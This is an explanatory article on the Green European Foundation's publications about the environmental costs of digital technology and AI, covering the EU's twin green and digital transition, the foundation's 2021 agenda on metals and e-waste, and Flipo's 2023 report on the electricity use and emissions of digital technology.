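# The Green European Foundation on the Environmental Costs of Digital Technology and AI

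## The foundation and the EU's twin green and digital transition

The Green European Foundation (GEF) is a political foundation that works across the European Union and is linked to the European Green Party, which brings together the national Green parties. Such foundations do research, public debate and training alongside a European political party, and the European Parliament pays most of their costs. Most of GEF's work concerns energy, welfare and democracy. Since 2021 it has also published on the metals, electricity and water that digital technology uses and the waste it produces, and more recently on AI. These texts respond to the EU's policy of pursuing decarbonisation and digitalisation together, known as the twin transition, on the view that each can help the other.

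### Structure, money and the status of the texts

The Green European Foundation describes itself as "affiliated to, but independent from" the European Green Party, though the party nominates some members of the General Assembly, which sets the foundation's direction. According to the foundation's *Our Network*, the assembly's members in June 2025 included 18 national foundations with full membership, among them Oikos and Etopia in Belgium, Wetenschappelijk Bureau GroenLinks in the Netherlands and the Heinrich Böll Foundation in Germany. The European Green Party and the Green group in the European Parliament nominated four members each, and the young Greens nominated one.

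GEF's money comes almost entirely from the European Parliament. Grant Thornton's *Independent auditor's report on the financial year ended 31 December 2024* (2025) records a grant of €2,334,983 for the year. With funds carried over from 2023, Parliament money made up about €2.55 million of GEF's €2.72 million in revenue, or 94%, and covered 95% of the costs eligible for support. In June 2026 the Parliament asked the Commission to propose raising the ceiling on such support to 100% of eligible costs. Member organisations contributed about €142,000 in 2024. GEF spent roughly €148,000 that year on studies and research, and €528,000 on seminars and exhibitions. A research budget of that size pays for reviews of existing evidence but little original measurement, which matters when reading the figures in GEF's publications.

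GEF organises its policy work through Knowledge Communities. In each, one or more experts write a political stock-take with proposals and then discuss it with a wider group. One on the "wellbeing economy" involved more than 60 people over a year. The Green European Foundation's *About GEF Knowledge Communities* currently lists communities on energy, welfare states, the internal market and gender, but none on digital technology or AI. GEF's work on those subjects has come from a joint project with national foundations and from its magazine, which helps explain why it does not read as a single programme.

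The Green European Foundation (GEF) does not necessarily share the views in the texts it publishes. *Bridging the Gap* (2025), a brief on the EU budget, states that its views are solely those of the authors and contributors, and not necessarily those of the European Parliament or GEF. The note on Nicoloso's *Gender Power*, an essay on energy and gender, separates the author's views from the Parliament's but does not distinguish them from GEF's. The Green European Journal, which GEF has published since 2012, is editorially independent, although its editor-in-chief is on GEF's staff list. Its articles are therefore better evidence of what Green writers are debating than of what the foundation thinks.

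Nor does a GEF employee's name make a text GEF's own. Taube Van Melkebeke, its head of policy, is a co-author of McCutcheon, Möller and Van Melkebeke (2025), *Green priorities for a better EU budget*, but the Heinrich Böll Foundation published that paper. Anyone who wants "GEF's position" on digital technology has to infer it from a body of work. The relevant items are these:

- 2021: the Green European Foundation's *Metals for a green and digital Europe*, a project that ended in an agenda for the sparing and circular use of metals.
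- 2023: a report on the energy use and emissions of digital technology.
- 2024 to 2026: reporting and essays on data centres and AI in the Green European Journal.
- May 2025: *Bridging the Gap*, on the EU's next long-term budget.

### Where the twin transition comes from

*A New Industrial Strategy for Europe*, published in March 2020 by the European Commission, the EU's executive, made the "twin ecological and digital transitions" a matter of industrial policy. Industry was to lead them and become more competitive by doing so. The Commission called the European Green Deal, its plan for climate neutrality by 2050, a growth strategy. It expected the digital sector to contribute by supplying clean technology to others and reducing its own carbon footprint. Soon after, the EU's pandemic recovery fund required member states to devote at least 37% of their plans to climate measures and at least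 20% to digital ones.

The Commission gave a fuller account of the supposed link in its 2022 Strategic Foresight Report, *Twinning the green and digital transitions in the new geopolitical context*. The report uses "twinning" to mean the capacity of the two transitions to reinforce each other. Renewable power would clean up the digital sector, but most of the argument concerns how digital technology would help the green transition. Sensors measure how a system uses energy or materials, software predicts what it will need next, and operators or automatic controls adjust it so that it wastes less. On an electricity grid, for instance, better forecasts and smart meters let consumers shift demand to windy or sunny hours, so the grid can absorb more variable renewable power. On a farm, sensors and satellite data allow smaller doses of water, fertiliser and pesticide.

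For the twin transition to help the climate, digital tools must cut emissions elsewhere by more than they cause. The Commission put information and communications technology at 5–9% of global electricity use and around 3% of greenhouse gas emissions. The sectors it hoped to improve (energy supply, transport, industry, buildings and agriculture) produced about 94% of EU emissions in 2019. This difference explains the appeal, because if digital technology causes 3 of every 100 units of emissions, it needs to cut the other 97 by only a little over 3% to offset its own emissions.

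The 3 units in that sum are emissions that already occur, while the savings are mostly projections and count only if they would not have happened anyway. Those emissions also grow as digital tools spread. The Commission cited a forecast that the sector's electricity use would rise from 1,988 terawatt-hours in 2020 to 3,200 in 2030. The EU had committed money to the twin transition before it had an agreed framework for measuring the environmental impact of digitalisation. The Commission acknowledged this gap and listed the creation of a framework among its areas for action.

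### The costs the mechanism has to cover

Estimates of digital technology's environmental impact depend on which stages of a product's life they count. A *life-cycle footprint* covers them all, from mining and manufacture through use to disposal. For a phone or a server, it begins with *critical raw materials*, such as lithium, cobalt and rare earths, which the EU lists as economically important and at risk of supply disruption. During use, much of the impact comes from *data centres*, buildings full of servers that store and process data, including the computing for AI. The last stage is *e-waste*, or discarded electrical and electronic equipment. The Commission thought the world might produce 75 million tonnes of it by 2030. An estimate that counts only the electricity a device uses leaves out mining, manufacture and disposal.

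An efficiency gain can also cause a *rebound effect*, a rise in use that cancels part or all of the saving. Suppose new servers need half the electricity for each task. If people run the same number of tasks, electricity consumption falls by 50%. If the lower cost leads them to run 50% more tasks, consumption is 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75 of the old level, so half the expected saving is lost. If they run more than twice as many tasks, consumption is higher than before. A planner can't tell from the efficiency figure alone which of these will happen.

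*Digital sufficiency* addresses that second number by limiting digital equipment, data and computing to what is needed, as distinct from making each unit more efficient. *Post-growth* is the broader idea that prosperity should no longer depend on growth in economic output. GEF has also published *Post-growth Future(s)*, a collection in which 20 contributors set out to imagine economies beyond growth. Its introduction states that "growth is past tense".

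### How GEF's texts treat the pairing

In its 2021 metals project, the Green European Foundation accepted the goal of a green and digital Europe. On the project page, it said that sensors, data and algorithms make a more sustainable use of resources possible, and noted how useful videoconferencing had been during the pandemic. But it worried that both transitions draw on the same metals, most of which the EU imports, and that data use was doubling every two to three years, faster than devices and networks were becoming more efficient. It asked whether Europeans should make "a more sparing use of joules and bytes". The 2023 report went further and emphasized the harm that digital technology does.

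Alba Berhami Sintomer and Sandra Tzvetkova of the climate think tank E3G wrote *Bridging the Gap* with Van Melkebeke ahead of the negotiations on the EU's long-term budget after 2027. They argue that the EU's ambitions exceed its resources. The budget has stayed near 1% of the EU's gross national income since the 1980s, whereas Mario Draghi's 2024 report on competitiveness called for an extra €800 billion of investment a year, at least a third of it public. *Bridging the Gap* calls for a much larger budget, paid for by higher national contributions, new EU revenues and joint borrowing. Within it, the green and digital transitions and their social dimensions should be "central and protected".

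The green transition, however, gets more weight in the brief than the digital one. Berhami Sintomer and colleagues call it the "strategic roadmap" for the whole economy and spend several paragraphs on its benefits. They mention digitalisation only in passing and do not discuss the energy or materials it uses. Their examples of priorities that deserve earmarked money include climate action, biodiversity, the UN's development goals and social equity, but not digital policy. The phrase "green and digital transitions" looks more like standard vocabulary in EU budget politics than a considered judgement about computing.

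The brief does recommend one relevant measure, which is for the EU to apply the "do no significant harm" principle more systematically so that projects that seriously damage the environment cannot receive EU money. Applied to digital spending, the principle could rule out a badly sited data centre or require its builders to improve the design.

The texts are largely compatible. One can want public money for digital infrastructure, insist on environmental conditions, and still hold that Europe should use less metal and less computing than it would if left to the market. But a harm test assesses projects one at a time, and a hundred data centres might each pass it yet together require more electricity and metal than the EU can supply cleanly. Digital sufficiency addresses this problem. *Bridging the Gap* includes a harm test but no limit on total use, which protected funding for digitalisation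 will tend to increase. The texts also differ over economic growth. Berhami Sintomer and colleagues support their case with the clean economy's 30% share of EU growth in 2023, while cautioning that GDP is an incomplete measure of wellbeing. *Post-growth Future(s)* would be unlikely to recommend a policy because it contributes to growth.

### The case against the pairing, and the reply

GEF's texts are mostly about the terms of the twin transition, whereas researchers led by Zora Kovacic at the Universitat Oberta de Catalunya in Spain have criticised the idea itself. In *The twin green and digital transition*, Kovacic, Casañas and colleagues (2024) asked why the EU still pairs the two transitions although its own institutions acknowledge the pitfalls. They analysed high-level EU policy documents and the member states' recovery plans, and found that the promise of digital innovation lets policymakers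 present conflicts between economic and environmental aims as synergies.

In the university's announcement, *The twin green and digital transition is putting environmental problems on the back burner*, Kovacic argues that the EU is seeking an advantage in digital markets and that environmental policy ends up serving the sustainability of the new digital sector. Problems that suit digital tools get attention, while soil degradation, biodiversity loss and water depletion get less because they are not digital problems. Kovacic calls this "lamp-posting", after the habit of searching where the light is. The two transitions also rest on opposed assumptions, since environmental policy starts from limits on what a society can do without wrecking ecosystems, whereas digital policy assumes that enough ingenuity can solve any problem.

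This is a serious objection, and the Commission's 2020 strategy, with its emphasis on competitiveness, supports it. However, an analysis of documents can show how officials justify a policy, but not whether smart grids save more carbon than they add. The recovery plans even offer slight evidence against the objection. Kovacic and colleagues found governments using the label to fund projects they already wanted, such as metro extensions and energy-efficient rebuilding after earthquakes. These are ordinary environmental investments that the digital agenda did not displace.

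Defenders of the pairing reply that it can work if governments steer it. The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, argued this in *Towards a green & digital future* (2022), the study behind the Foresight Report. Its researchers observed that the green transition needs a political push, while private companies drive the digital one regardless. They concluded that governments must manage the two together. Their conditions included prices that reflect environmental costs, measures against rebound effects and a smaller footprint across the life cycle of digital products.

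They started from a climate-neutral Europe in 2050 and worked backwards to the technologies that could help bring it about. They did not assess how likely their ten case studies were to succeed, so their findings list requirements without estimating how likely governments are to meet them. A later working paper from the same centre, Muñoz de Bustillo Llorente (2024), *A Critical Review of the Digital and Green Twin Transitions*, again weighed efficiency gains against the risk of significant backlash from rebound effects.

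Kovacic and colleagues had anticipated this reply. They found that the twin transition draws its legitimacy partly from the claim that institutions can steer it and avoid the known risks. If so, the promise to steer it also needs testing, by looking at whether the EU sets binding limits.

In a May 2026 briefing, the European Environment Agency, which cites Kovacic's work, partly accepted the critics' position. It still holds that combining the green and digital transitions can benefit the environment, but it considers efficiency gains alone unlikely to reduce resource use and emissions in absolute terms. It asks for explicit targets for the energy and material footprints of digital infrastructure, and for sufficiency policies that address demand, an approach close to that of GEF's 2023 report. The agency also acknowledges that developments in the United States and China largely shape the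 digital economy, so Europe can steer only part of it. It warns that environmental gains will probably stay small if governments treat digitalisation mainly as a driver of growth and competitiveness, although it opens the briefing by giving competitiveness, resilience and strategic autonomy as the reasons to pursue the twin transition.

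## Metals and electronic waste: the 2021 agenda for action

GEF asked for limits on metal use in October 2021 in *Metals for a Green and Digital Europe: An Agenda for Action*, nearly five years before the European Environment Agency's 2026 request for targets on the materials in digital infrastructure. Richard Wouters of Wetenschappelijk Bureau GroenLinks, the Dutch Greens' think tank, wrote the agenda after webinars and an online consultation with hundreds of experts, politicians and activists. The Portuguese edition, the Green European Foundation's *Metais para uma europa verde e digital* (2021), lists 64 measures for the EU and national governments and nine for local ones. The measures aim to use metal sparingly, keep it in circulation, and responsibly obtain whatever Europe still has to mine or import.

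### Why metals could run short

The metals that the green and digital transitions compete for include copper, which wind farms, electric cars and phones all use, and rare earths, which most of these also need for magnets. Rare earths are a group of 17 metals that are hard to extract but not especially rare. Phone and car batteries use lithium and cobalt, while touchscreens and some solar cells use indium. Renewable power also takes more metal than fossil power, because replacing one coal plant requires a whole wind farm, plus batteries for the hours without wind.

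Wouters describes several ways supply could fall behind demand. A new mine takes 5 to 20 years to build. Miners extract cobalt and indium mostly as by-products of other metals, so higher prices do not quickly increase supply. Governments can withhold supplies, as China had already done with rare earths. Ores are also getting poorer. Copper ore contained 10–20% metal in the late nineteenth century and contains about 0.5% now, so a tonne of copper requires 200 tonnes of rock.

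Wouters concludes from the last point that extractable copper could run out within a century if mining keeps growing by 3% a year. This is the weakest part of the case. At that rate, annual output would be about 19 times today's after a hundred years. Long before it reached that level, high prices would lead manufacturers to use more aluminium and make more scrap worth recycling. Poorer ore is better evidence that each tonne of copper will take more energy to produce and create more waste.

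The claim that the EU imports 75–100% of most metals comes from the European Commission's *Critical Raw Materials Resilience* (2020), but the figures in the Commission's table vary more widely. It lists net import reliance as 100% for lithium and rare earths and 86% for cobalt, but only 31% for gallium and germanium, which are used in chips and optical fibre. It also lists the EU as a net exporter of indium. Europe therefore depended on imports most heavily for batteries and magnets, and less for some metals typical of electronics. The lower figures are only partly reassuring, because the table covers raw materials and not the metal inside imported phones and laptops. China also produced 80% of the world's gallium and germanium, and has since restricted exports of both.

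The damage from mining falls mostly on the Global South. Wouters describes how lithium extraction in Chile takes water from farmers and wildlife. Wouters also describes mining in the Democratic Republic of Congo, where men get most of the jobs while women bear most of the loss of farmland and clean water. People there did little to cause climate change, and Wouters asks why they should also bear the harms of the solution.

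### How much of the tenfold growth is digital?

On its project page, the Green European Foundation warned that European demand for rare earths for digital technologies, electric cars and wind turbines could grow tenfold by 2050. The figure comes from the same European Commission document, but there it applies only to the rare earths in permanent magnets: dysprosium, neodymium, praseodymium and samarium.

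It draws on a foresight study the Commission published at the same time, *Critical Raw Materials for Strategic Technologies and Sectors in the EU*. The researchers estimated how many electric vehicles and wind turbines the EU would build under different climate scenarios, then multiplied those numbers by the amount of metal in each. For electric transport, they expected rare-earth demand in 2050 to be 5 to 10 times the 2018 level. In the most extreme scenario, wind power could add up to 15 times current consumption. They analysed the supply chains of digital technology in less detail than those of other technologies.

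The Commission did not say how much of the tenfold rise would come from digital technology, but a rough estimate is possible. Wouters notes that phones, laptops and desktop computers account for about 10% of neodymium use. If today's total use is 100 units, a tenfold rise would add 900. If those devices doubled their use from 10 units to 20, they would account for 10 of the 900, or about 1%. To account for even a tenth of the growth, their use would also have to rise tenfold. The true digital share may be higher, because the 10% excludes some equipment, such as the hard drives in data centres. Still, cars and turbines account for most of the projected growth. Digital devices will therefore compete with the energy transition for metal, but the tenfold figure is a poor guide to how much metal digitalisation itself will need.

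Newer projections also focus on energy. Carrara, Bobba and colleagues updated the work for the Joint Research Centre in *Supply chain analysis and material demand forecast in strategic technologies and sectors* (2023). According to the trade site MiningSEE, they expect EU demand for rare earths in wind turbines to rise 4.5-fold by 2030 and 5.5-fold by 2050. These figures cover only wind turbines, so they don't show whether the tenfold estimate is right.

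### The cobalt in a phone

The agenda's measures would apply at several stages of a phone battery's life. Its cobalt was probably mined in Congo, which supplies about 60% of the world's total. Some comes from large industrial mines and some from people, sometimes children, who dig by hand in dangerous conditions. Refiners, mostly in China, purify the metal, and a battery maker puts it into the cathode, the positive electrode. The owner may replace the phone after two or three years because the battery holds less charge or the software updates have stopped.

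The old phone then goes into a drawer, a rubbish bin or a collection point. If it reaches a good recycler, workers take out the battery and a specialised plant recovers most of the cobalt. In 2020 the European Commission reported that recycled material met 22% of EU demand for cobalt and none of its demand for lithium. The rare earths in the loudspeaker's tiny magnets are recycled less than cobalt. The Commission reported that recycled material met 3% of demand for the lighter rare earths and 8% for the heavier ones, while Wouters puts their recycling rate below 1%.

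Wouters proposes measures for each stage of a phone's life. Due diligence rules would make the manufacturer check conditions at the mine. Spare parts and longer software support would delay replacement, a deposit would give the owner a reason to return the phone, and design rules would make the phone easier to take apart. A phone kept for four years instead of two needs half as much metal per year of use. If the owner has to replace the battery, the saving applies to the copper, gold and rare earths but not to the cobalt, which is in the battery.

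### Using metal sparingly

The first measure on the Green European Foundation's list is an EU target for cutting resource use by 2030 and again by 2040, with a separate target for newly mined metal. This measure would limit total resource use most directly, while the others affect particular products or habits.

Of these, car sharing has the largest estimated saving. Wouters calculates that if one shared electric car replaced five petrol or diesel cars, the EU would need only half the forecast lithium and cobalt. City governments would encourage this by removing parking spaces for private cars and improving cycling routes and public transport. None of the digital measures has an estimate of the metal it would save.

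The main instrument for digital products would be ecodesign law, which sets conditions a product must meet before a company can sell it in the EU. Wouters wants to extend it to software, because bloated programs slow down old devices, which leads people to buy new ones. Users would be able to remove pre-installed apps and reverse updates that add features. Other rules would limit the data in online video, games and advertisements. This would save hardware less directly, by lowering peak traffic so that operators need fewer servers, cables and antennas. Wouters also proposed a ban on personalised advertising, and a standard measure of the computing that AI models require. Developers would have to report the result, and public bodies could use it when choosing what to buy.

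The most drastic proposal would allow the Commission to ban the use of critical materials in non-essential products during shortages. Wouters argues that demand for gadgets, jewellery and mobile phones should not hold up the energy transition. Officials would have to decide which phones are essential, but the agenda includes no method for doing so.

### Keeping metal in circulation

Under Wouters's design rules, a company would have to know how to recover a product's parts and materials before selling it. A digital product passport would tell repairers and recyclers what a device contains and how to dismantle it. Minimum levels of recycled content would guarantee buyers for recovered metal, which otherwise has to compete with mined metal whose price rarely includes the environmental damage. National governments would charge producers lower waste fees for durable devices, cut VAT on repairs,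 and set up a producer-funded discount on repairs for customers.

Wouters accepts that recycling cannot meet Europe's immediate needs. Today's scrap comes from products sold years ago, when sales were lower. If sales grow at a yearly rate *g*, products last *L* years and recyclers recover a share *r* of the metal, then recycled metal can meet at most *r* / (1 + *g*)<sup>*L*</sup> of current demand. With growth of 20% a year, a ten-year life and 90% recovery, the limit is 0.9 / 6.2, or about 15%. Wouters cites a forecast by the campaign group Transport & Environment that old car batteries will supply only 6% of the lithium for new ones in 2030.

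Phones, by contrast, last only a few years, and their sales are no longer growing quickly. Their metals are lost mainly because people don't hand in old phones and recyclers don't recover some of the metals. Policy can reduce both problems sooner.

### Obtaining metal responsibly

The central proposal is an EU law that would require every company on the European market to identify and remedy harm to people and the environment along its supply chain. Companies that failed to do so would face penalties, and victims could sue them. Wouters wanted the Commission to recognise only industry schemes with the strictest standards, such as those of the Initiative for Responsible Mining Assurance (IRMA). IRMA quotes this recommendation in its own material. These measures would save little metal directly, but they could help recycled metal compete by making irresponsibly mined metal more expensive.

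Wouters also wants the EU to help poorer countries refine their own ores and keep more of the profit. In 2019, the Commission instead went to the World Trade Organization to challenge Indonesia's ban on nickel ore exports. Wouters warned that this would alienate supplier countries and might not secure any nickel. A panel ruled for the EU in 2022, but Indonesia appealed and kept the ban. Wouters acknowledges that helping producer countries could also reduce Europe's supply, because Indonesia may have less nickel to sell if it makes its own batteries.

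### What became law

The EU has since legislated on much of the agenda. Its main laws on repair and recycling follow the agenda's direction, usually with weaker requirements or later deadlines, but it has made no progress towards the proposed limits on total consumption.

| Proposal in 2021 | Position in EU law |
|---|---|
| Targets for cutting the use of newly mined metal | No binding target |
| Power to bar critical materials from non-essential products in a shortage | Not adopted |
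| Copper, nickel, zinc and molybdenum on the critical list | Copper and nickel added |
| Recycling 98% of the cobalt, nickel and copper in car batteries by 2030, and 90% of the lithium | The 2023 Batteries Regulation requires 95% and 80% by the end of 2031 |
| Eight years of software updates, and affordable spare parts for everyone | For phones and tablets since June 2025: five years of updates and seven years of parts, counted from the end of sales |
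| A compulsory repairability score | On the energy label of phones and tablets since June 2025 |
| A stricter ban on waste exports | Ban on all e-waste exports to countries outside the OECD, the club of mostly rich economies, since January 2025 |
| Due diligence for all companies, with liability for harm | Adopted in 2024, then cut back to the largest companies |
| No new mines in Natura 2000 nature reserves | No general ban |
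| Data limits for video, games and advertisements | Not adopted |

Two other laws extend the repair rules. The 2024 ecodesign regulation allows the Commission to set durability and recycling requirements for most physical goods, and introduces the digital product passport. A directive on the right to repair, which took effect in July 2026, requires manufacturers of phones and certain other products to repair them for a reasonable price even after the guarantee expires. But in December 2025 the Parliament and national governments agreed to weaken the due diligence law, limiting it to companies with more than 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion in turnover and removing its EU-wide rule on liability.

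The most important new law on metals is the Critical Raw Materials Act of 2024. It sets benchmarks for the "strategic" materials that matter most to energy, digital technology and defence. By 2030 the EU should mine 10% of what it uses each year, process 40% and recycle 25%. It should also get no more than 65% of any strategic material from a single country outside the EU. Selected projects receive faster permits, within 27 months for a mine and 15 months for a processing or recycling plant. In March 2025 the Commission chose the first 47 projects inside the EU.

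Like the agenda, the Act addresses recycling and dependence on China. It calls for efforts to moderate the growth in consumption but gives no figure. The two differ in purpose. Wouters wanted copper and nickel on the list so that governments would conserve them for future generations, whereas listing them under the Act makes it easier to open mines.

### Europe's e-waste since 2021

In 2021 Wouters reported that the EU recycled less than 40% of its e-waste. Later figures suggest that collection remains a large part of the problem. FutuRaM, an EU-funded research project, estimated in 2025 that the EU, Britain, Iceland, Norway and Switzerland produced 10.7 million tonnes of e-waste in 2022, and that official systems collected and properly treated about 54% of it. The e-waste contained roughly 1 million tonnes of critical raw materials, of which recyclers recovered about 400,000 tonnes.

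Most of that 40% is copper and aluminium, which the EU now counts as critical and recyclers have long known how to recover. Recyclers recover almost none of the rare earths, because each device contains very little and shredding scatters the rare-earth magnets among the steel. Better collection would therefore yield much more copper but few extra rare earths, unless manufacturers make magnets easier to remove and someone builds plants to process them. Worldwide, the United Nations counted 62 million tonnes of e-waste in 2022 and could document proper collection and recycling for only 22% of it.

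### The case for more European mines

The mining and metals industries share the agenda's worry about imports, but they want to produce more in Europe. Euromines (2024), the mining industry's association, calls more mining in the EU "the necessary and responsible choice". It expects world demand for copper and aluminium to almost double, and argues that European mines would both secure supply and reduce environmental damage globally.

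Eurometaux, the metals producers' association, makes a more detailed case in *A European Metals Action Plan Fit for the Energy and Digital Transitions* (2025). Electricity costs two to three times as much in Europe as in the United States, and European smelters cannot pass on their higher costs because world markets set metal prices. Twenty aluminium, silicon and zinc plants have closed since 2020. The association wants 10 new mines, 15 processing plants and 15 recycling plants by 2030, and asks for cheaper power, public finance and quicker permits. It also describes the EU's due diligence and reporting laws as a bureaucratic burden that harms competitiveness.

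Wouters is open to new mines in Europe, accepting that they would make supply more secure and that European environmental law would make them cleaner than many mines elsewhere. Wouters also sees some justice in Europeans living with the damage that their consumption causes, but wants companies to look first in existing mines and old waste heaps. The Swedish state company LKAB, for example, planned to extract rare earths from the waste of its iron mines and expected to meet about 10% of EU demand. For new sites, Wouters would require broad local support, full compliance with EU environmental law and a ban on mining in Natura 2000 areas. In 2016 a Swedish rare-earth project at Norra Kärr lost its mining lease after a court found that the authorities had breached the EU's Habitats Directive. Wouters cites this as proof that the law works, while the Swedish mining industry calls the directive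 an obstacle to the energy transition.

Wouters and Eurometaux both want more recycling plants in Europe and fewer exports of scrap. They disagree most over energy costs. Wouters would phase out tax discounts for large energy users, including metal producers, and end their free carbon allowances. A carbon charge on imports was meant to protect producers from foreign competitors, but Eurometaux considers the EU's version poorly suited to its metals. If Eurometaux is right, the agenda's energy measures could close more of the smelters needed for its recycling plans. But Wouters also proposes public contracts to cover the cost of cutting emissions, so the outcome would depend on how generous those contracts were.

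New mines will not solve the problem soon. In 2020 the European Commission expected European sources to meet 80% of the EU's lithium demand by 2025, but they fell far short. Eurometaux (2022) conceded that Europe would rely on imports for another 15 years even if domestic investment succeeded. For the rest of this decade, Europe can therefore manage its dependence mainly by choosing its suppliers, collecting more of its waste and using less metal.

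## Electricity, emissions and digital sufficiency: the 2023 report

In March 2023 GEF turned from the metal in digital devices to the energy they use, publishing *El lado oculto de lo digital* ("The hidden side of digital technology") in Spanish with its partner Transición Verde. The 12-page report (Flipo, 2023) argues that this energy use is unsustainable and that environmentalists noticed it far too late. Fabrice Flipo teaches philosophy at the Institut Mines-Télécom, a French group of engineering schools, and has written a book on degrowth. The Fondation de l'Écologie Politique, a French green foundation, first issued the text in July 2020, so most of its figures describe the late 2010s.

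Flipo first adds up the energy that digital technology uses, then asks why so few people had objected. The text doesn't list recommendations, so readers have to draw the case for limiting use from both parts.

### Tracing the headline figures

On its web page for the report, the Green European Foundation (2023) states that digital technology "currently" uses 10% of the world's electricity and causes 3–4% of greenhouse gas emissions, rising by over 9% a year. Flipo's source is *Lean ICT* (2019), a study by The Shift Project, a Paris think tank on the energy transition. The study's working group found no global figures based on measurement, so it updated a 2015 model by Anders Andrae and Tomas Edler with newer data on internet traffic and device sales. The model covers data centres, networks and devices, including televisions and connected sensors. It also counts the energy used to make them,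 about 45% of the total.

The Shift Project's updated model puts the sector's energy use at 2,373 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2015 and 3,622 TWh in 2020. Flipo gives two shares of world electricity, 10% in the opening paragraph and 14% a page later. Dividing the model's results by the 22,000 TWh that Flipo uses for world consumption gives about 11% for 2015 and 14% for 2018, so the two shares may refer to different years. Both could be too high, since the European Commission's Foresight Report cited 1,988 TWh for 2020, little more than half of the Shift Project's figure.

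The 9% is the yearly growth rate of energy use. For emissions, The Shift Project estimated 8% a year, and Flipo gives 7% at one point. More recently, The Shift Project has put the average growth of the sector's footprint at 6% a year. A quantity growing at a yearly rate *g* doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*) years, which is about eight years at 9% (Flipo says nine) and twelve at 6%. In 2019 The Shift Project warned that the sector's share of emissions could reach 8% by 2025. At 6% growth, a share of 3–4% in 2020 would have reached 4–5% by then if world emissions stayed level.

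Flipo also warns that digital technology could cancel at least 20% of the emission cuts needed to meet the Paris Agreement. The Shift Project had compared about 2.1 billion tonnes of additional digital emissions over five years with the 11 billion tonnes the world needed to cut, a share of 19%. Slower growth would lower that share too.

### What the other estimates count

The European Environment Agency's *Artificial intelligence and sustainable consumption in Europe* gives much smaller figures, about 1.5% of the world's electricity and 3% of Europe's in 2024. These figures cover only data centres, not devices such as televisions and routers or the factories that make them.

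Estimates for the whole sector also vary. *The Impact of Information Technology on Energy Consumption and Carbon Emissions* (Gelenbe and Caseau, 2015) and the Real Instituto Elcano's *Digitalización con descarbonización* (2021) give two others. *Evaluation de l'impact environnemental du numérique en France* (Brilland, Fangeat and colleagues, 2025) gives an official figure for France, calculated for ADEME, the state agency for the ecological transition.

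| Estimate | Coverage | Share of electricity | Share of emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gelenbe and Caseau, 2012 | Computers, networks and data centres worldwide | 4.7% | Not compared here |
| Flipo, late 2010s | Whole sector worldwide, with manufacturing | 10% or 14% | 3–4% |
| Real Instituto Elcano, 2018–2020 | Whole sector worldwide | 7% | 5% of CO<sub>2</sub> |
| Brilland and colleagues, 2022 | Whole sector, France | 11% | 4.4% of the national carbon footprint |
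| European Environment Agency, 2024 | Data centres only | 1.5% (world), 3% (Europe) | Not compared here |

Flipo first put digital technology's share of France's electricity at 8%, a figure from *Réduire la consommation énergétique du numérique*, a 2019 government report by Mireille Campana and colleagues, and later wrote 10%. The official figure is 11%, or 51.5 TWh, which suggests that Flipo was not exaggerating on this point.

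The French carbon figures also show how a change of method can look like growth. ADEME and the telecoms regulator Arcep had put digital emissions at 17.2 million tonnes in 2020, or 2.5% of the national total. Two years later the estimate was 29.5 million tonnes, 72% more. But the earlier study had left out data centres abroad that serve French users, and the new one also assumed larger televisions and used better network data. The newer figure still leaves out the growth of generative AI.

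### The projection to 2070

Flipo's most alarming claim is that before 2070 digital technology could use as much energy as the whole world did in 2010. It comes from *Rebooting the IT Revolution* (2015), in which the Semiconductor Industry Association, an American trade body, and its research partner called for a new government-backed research programme. The calculation, in an appendix, extends the past growth of the world's computing capacity for decades, converts the computing into a number of bits switched, and multiplies that by the energy each switch takes. It holds the energy per switch at 10<sup>−14</sup> joules, the low end for systems of the time. The appendix gives 2040 as the date by which, on these assumptions, computing would need more energy than the world produces.

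The association was explaining why chips had to improve, not predicting that they wouldn't. It set a practical target of 10<sup>−17</sup> joules, at which the same computing would need a thousandth of the energy. By similar reasoning, it found that storing the world's data in 2040 would take about a hundred times more silicon than wafer makers would supply. Steady growth of 9% a year is also impossible to sustain, since it would take digital technology from 3.3% of the world's energy in 2020 to the equivalent of all of it by about 2060.

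Flipo is right that efficiency gains have a limit. Koomey's law, named after the energy researcher Jonathan Koomey, describes a doubling of computing per unit of energy every 1.57 years. A thousandfold gain takes about ten doublings, so chips improving at that pace from 2015 would have reached the practical target in the early 2030s. The theoretical minimum, about 3 × 10<sup>−21</sup> joules, is much further off. The limit is a good reason not to count on gains continuing indefinitely, but it does not support the date of 2070.

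### Data growth and the rebound effect

The Green European Foundation's metals project gave a range for how long data use takes to double, with a midpoint of 2.5 years. At that rate, data use would grow by 32% a year (2<sup>1/2.5</sup> ≈ 1.32), and energy per unit of data would have to fall by about 24% a year (1 − 1/1.32) to keep energy consumption constant.

That is a demanding rate, though Koomey's law implies an even faster fall of 36% a year for processors. But processors are only part of the system, and the energy used by the rest depends only loosely on the amount of data. A home router draws about the same power whether its owner sends emails or watches films, and the energy used in manufacturing depends on how many devices people buy.

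Measuring a rebound effect requires an estimate of how much use would have grown without the efficiency gain, so growth in data use alone does not show one. Suppose data use rises by 32% in a year, energy per unit of data falls by 24%, and total energy consumption stays at 100 units. If data use would have grown by 32% anyway, there is no rebound. If it would have grown by only 20%, energy consumption without the gain would have been 120 units. The gain should then have reduced consumption to 91 units, saving 29, but it saved only 20. The rebound is the difference of 9 units, or 31% of the expected saving.

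Few of the figures in this debate allow that calculation. Arcep's *Enquête annuelle « Pour un numérique soutenable »* (2025) reports that French data centres' electricity use rose by 38% in three years even though they became more efficient. Efficiency gains evidently did not keep up with demand, but they may not have caused it. The Shift Project's example of a rebound is the smartphone, whose battery capacity rose by 50% in five years while owners recharged it about as often as before. Phones also gained new functions in those years, and some people would have wanted those functions anyway.

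The Shift Project also cites Christopher Magee and Tessaleno Devezas, who studied 57 cases and found that technical progress had not automatically reduced the use of materials. This is better evidence against relying on efficiency alone, although their study covers far more than digital technology. The European Environment Agency says that rebound effects depend on context and are often underestimated. A government therefore cannot account for them by subtracting the same percentage from every promised saving.

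### Why Flipo does not leave it to consumers

Flipo's argument for restraint would hold even if rebound effects were modest. It concerns lock-in, the economist W. Brian Arthur's term for early choices making a technology hard to leave. Flipo links this to the philosopher Ivan Illich's "radical monopoly", in which one type of product, whatever the brand, dominates how people meet an ordinary need. Someone whose bank has closed its branches needs a phone or a computer regardless of its footprint. Flipo maintains that consumers never chose the technological path their lives now depend on, so asking them individually to use less would miss much of the problem.

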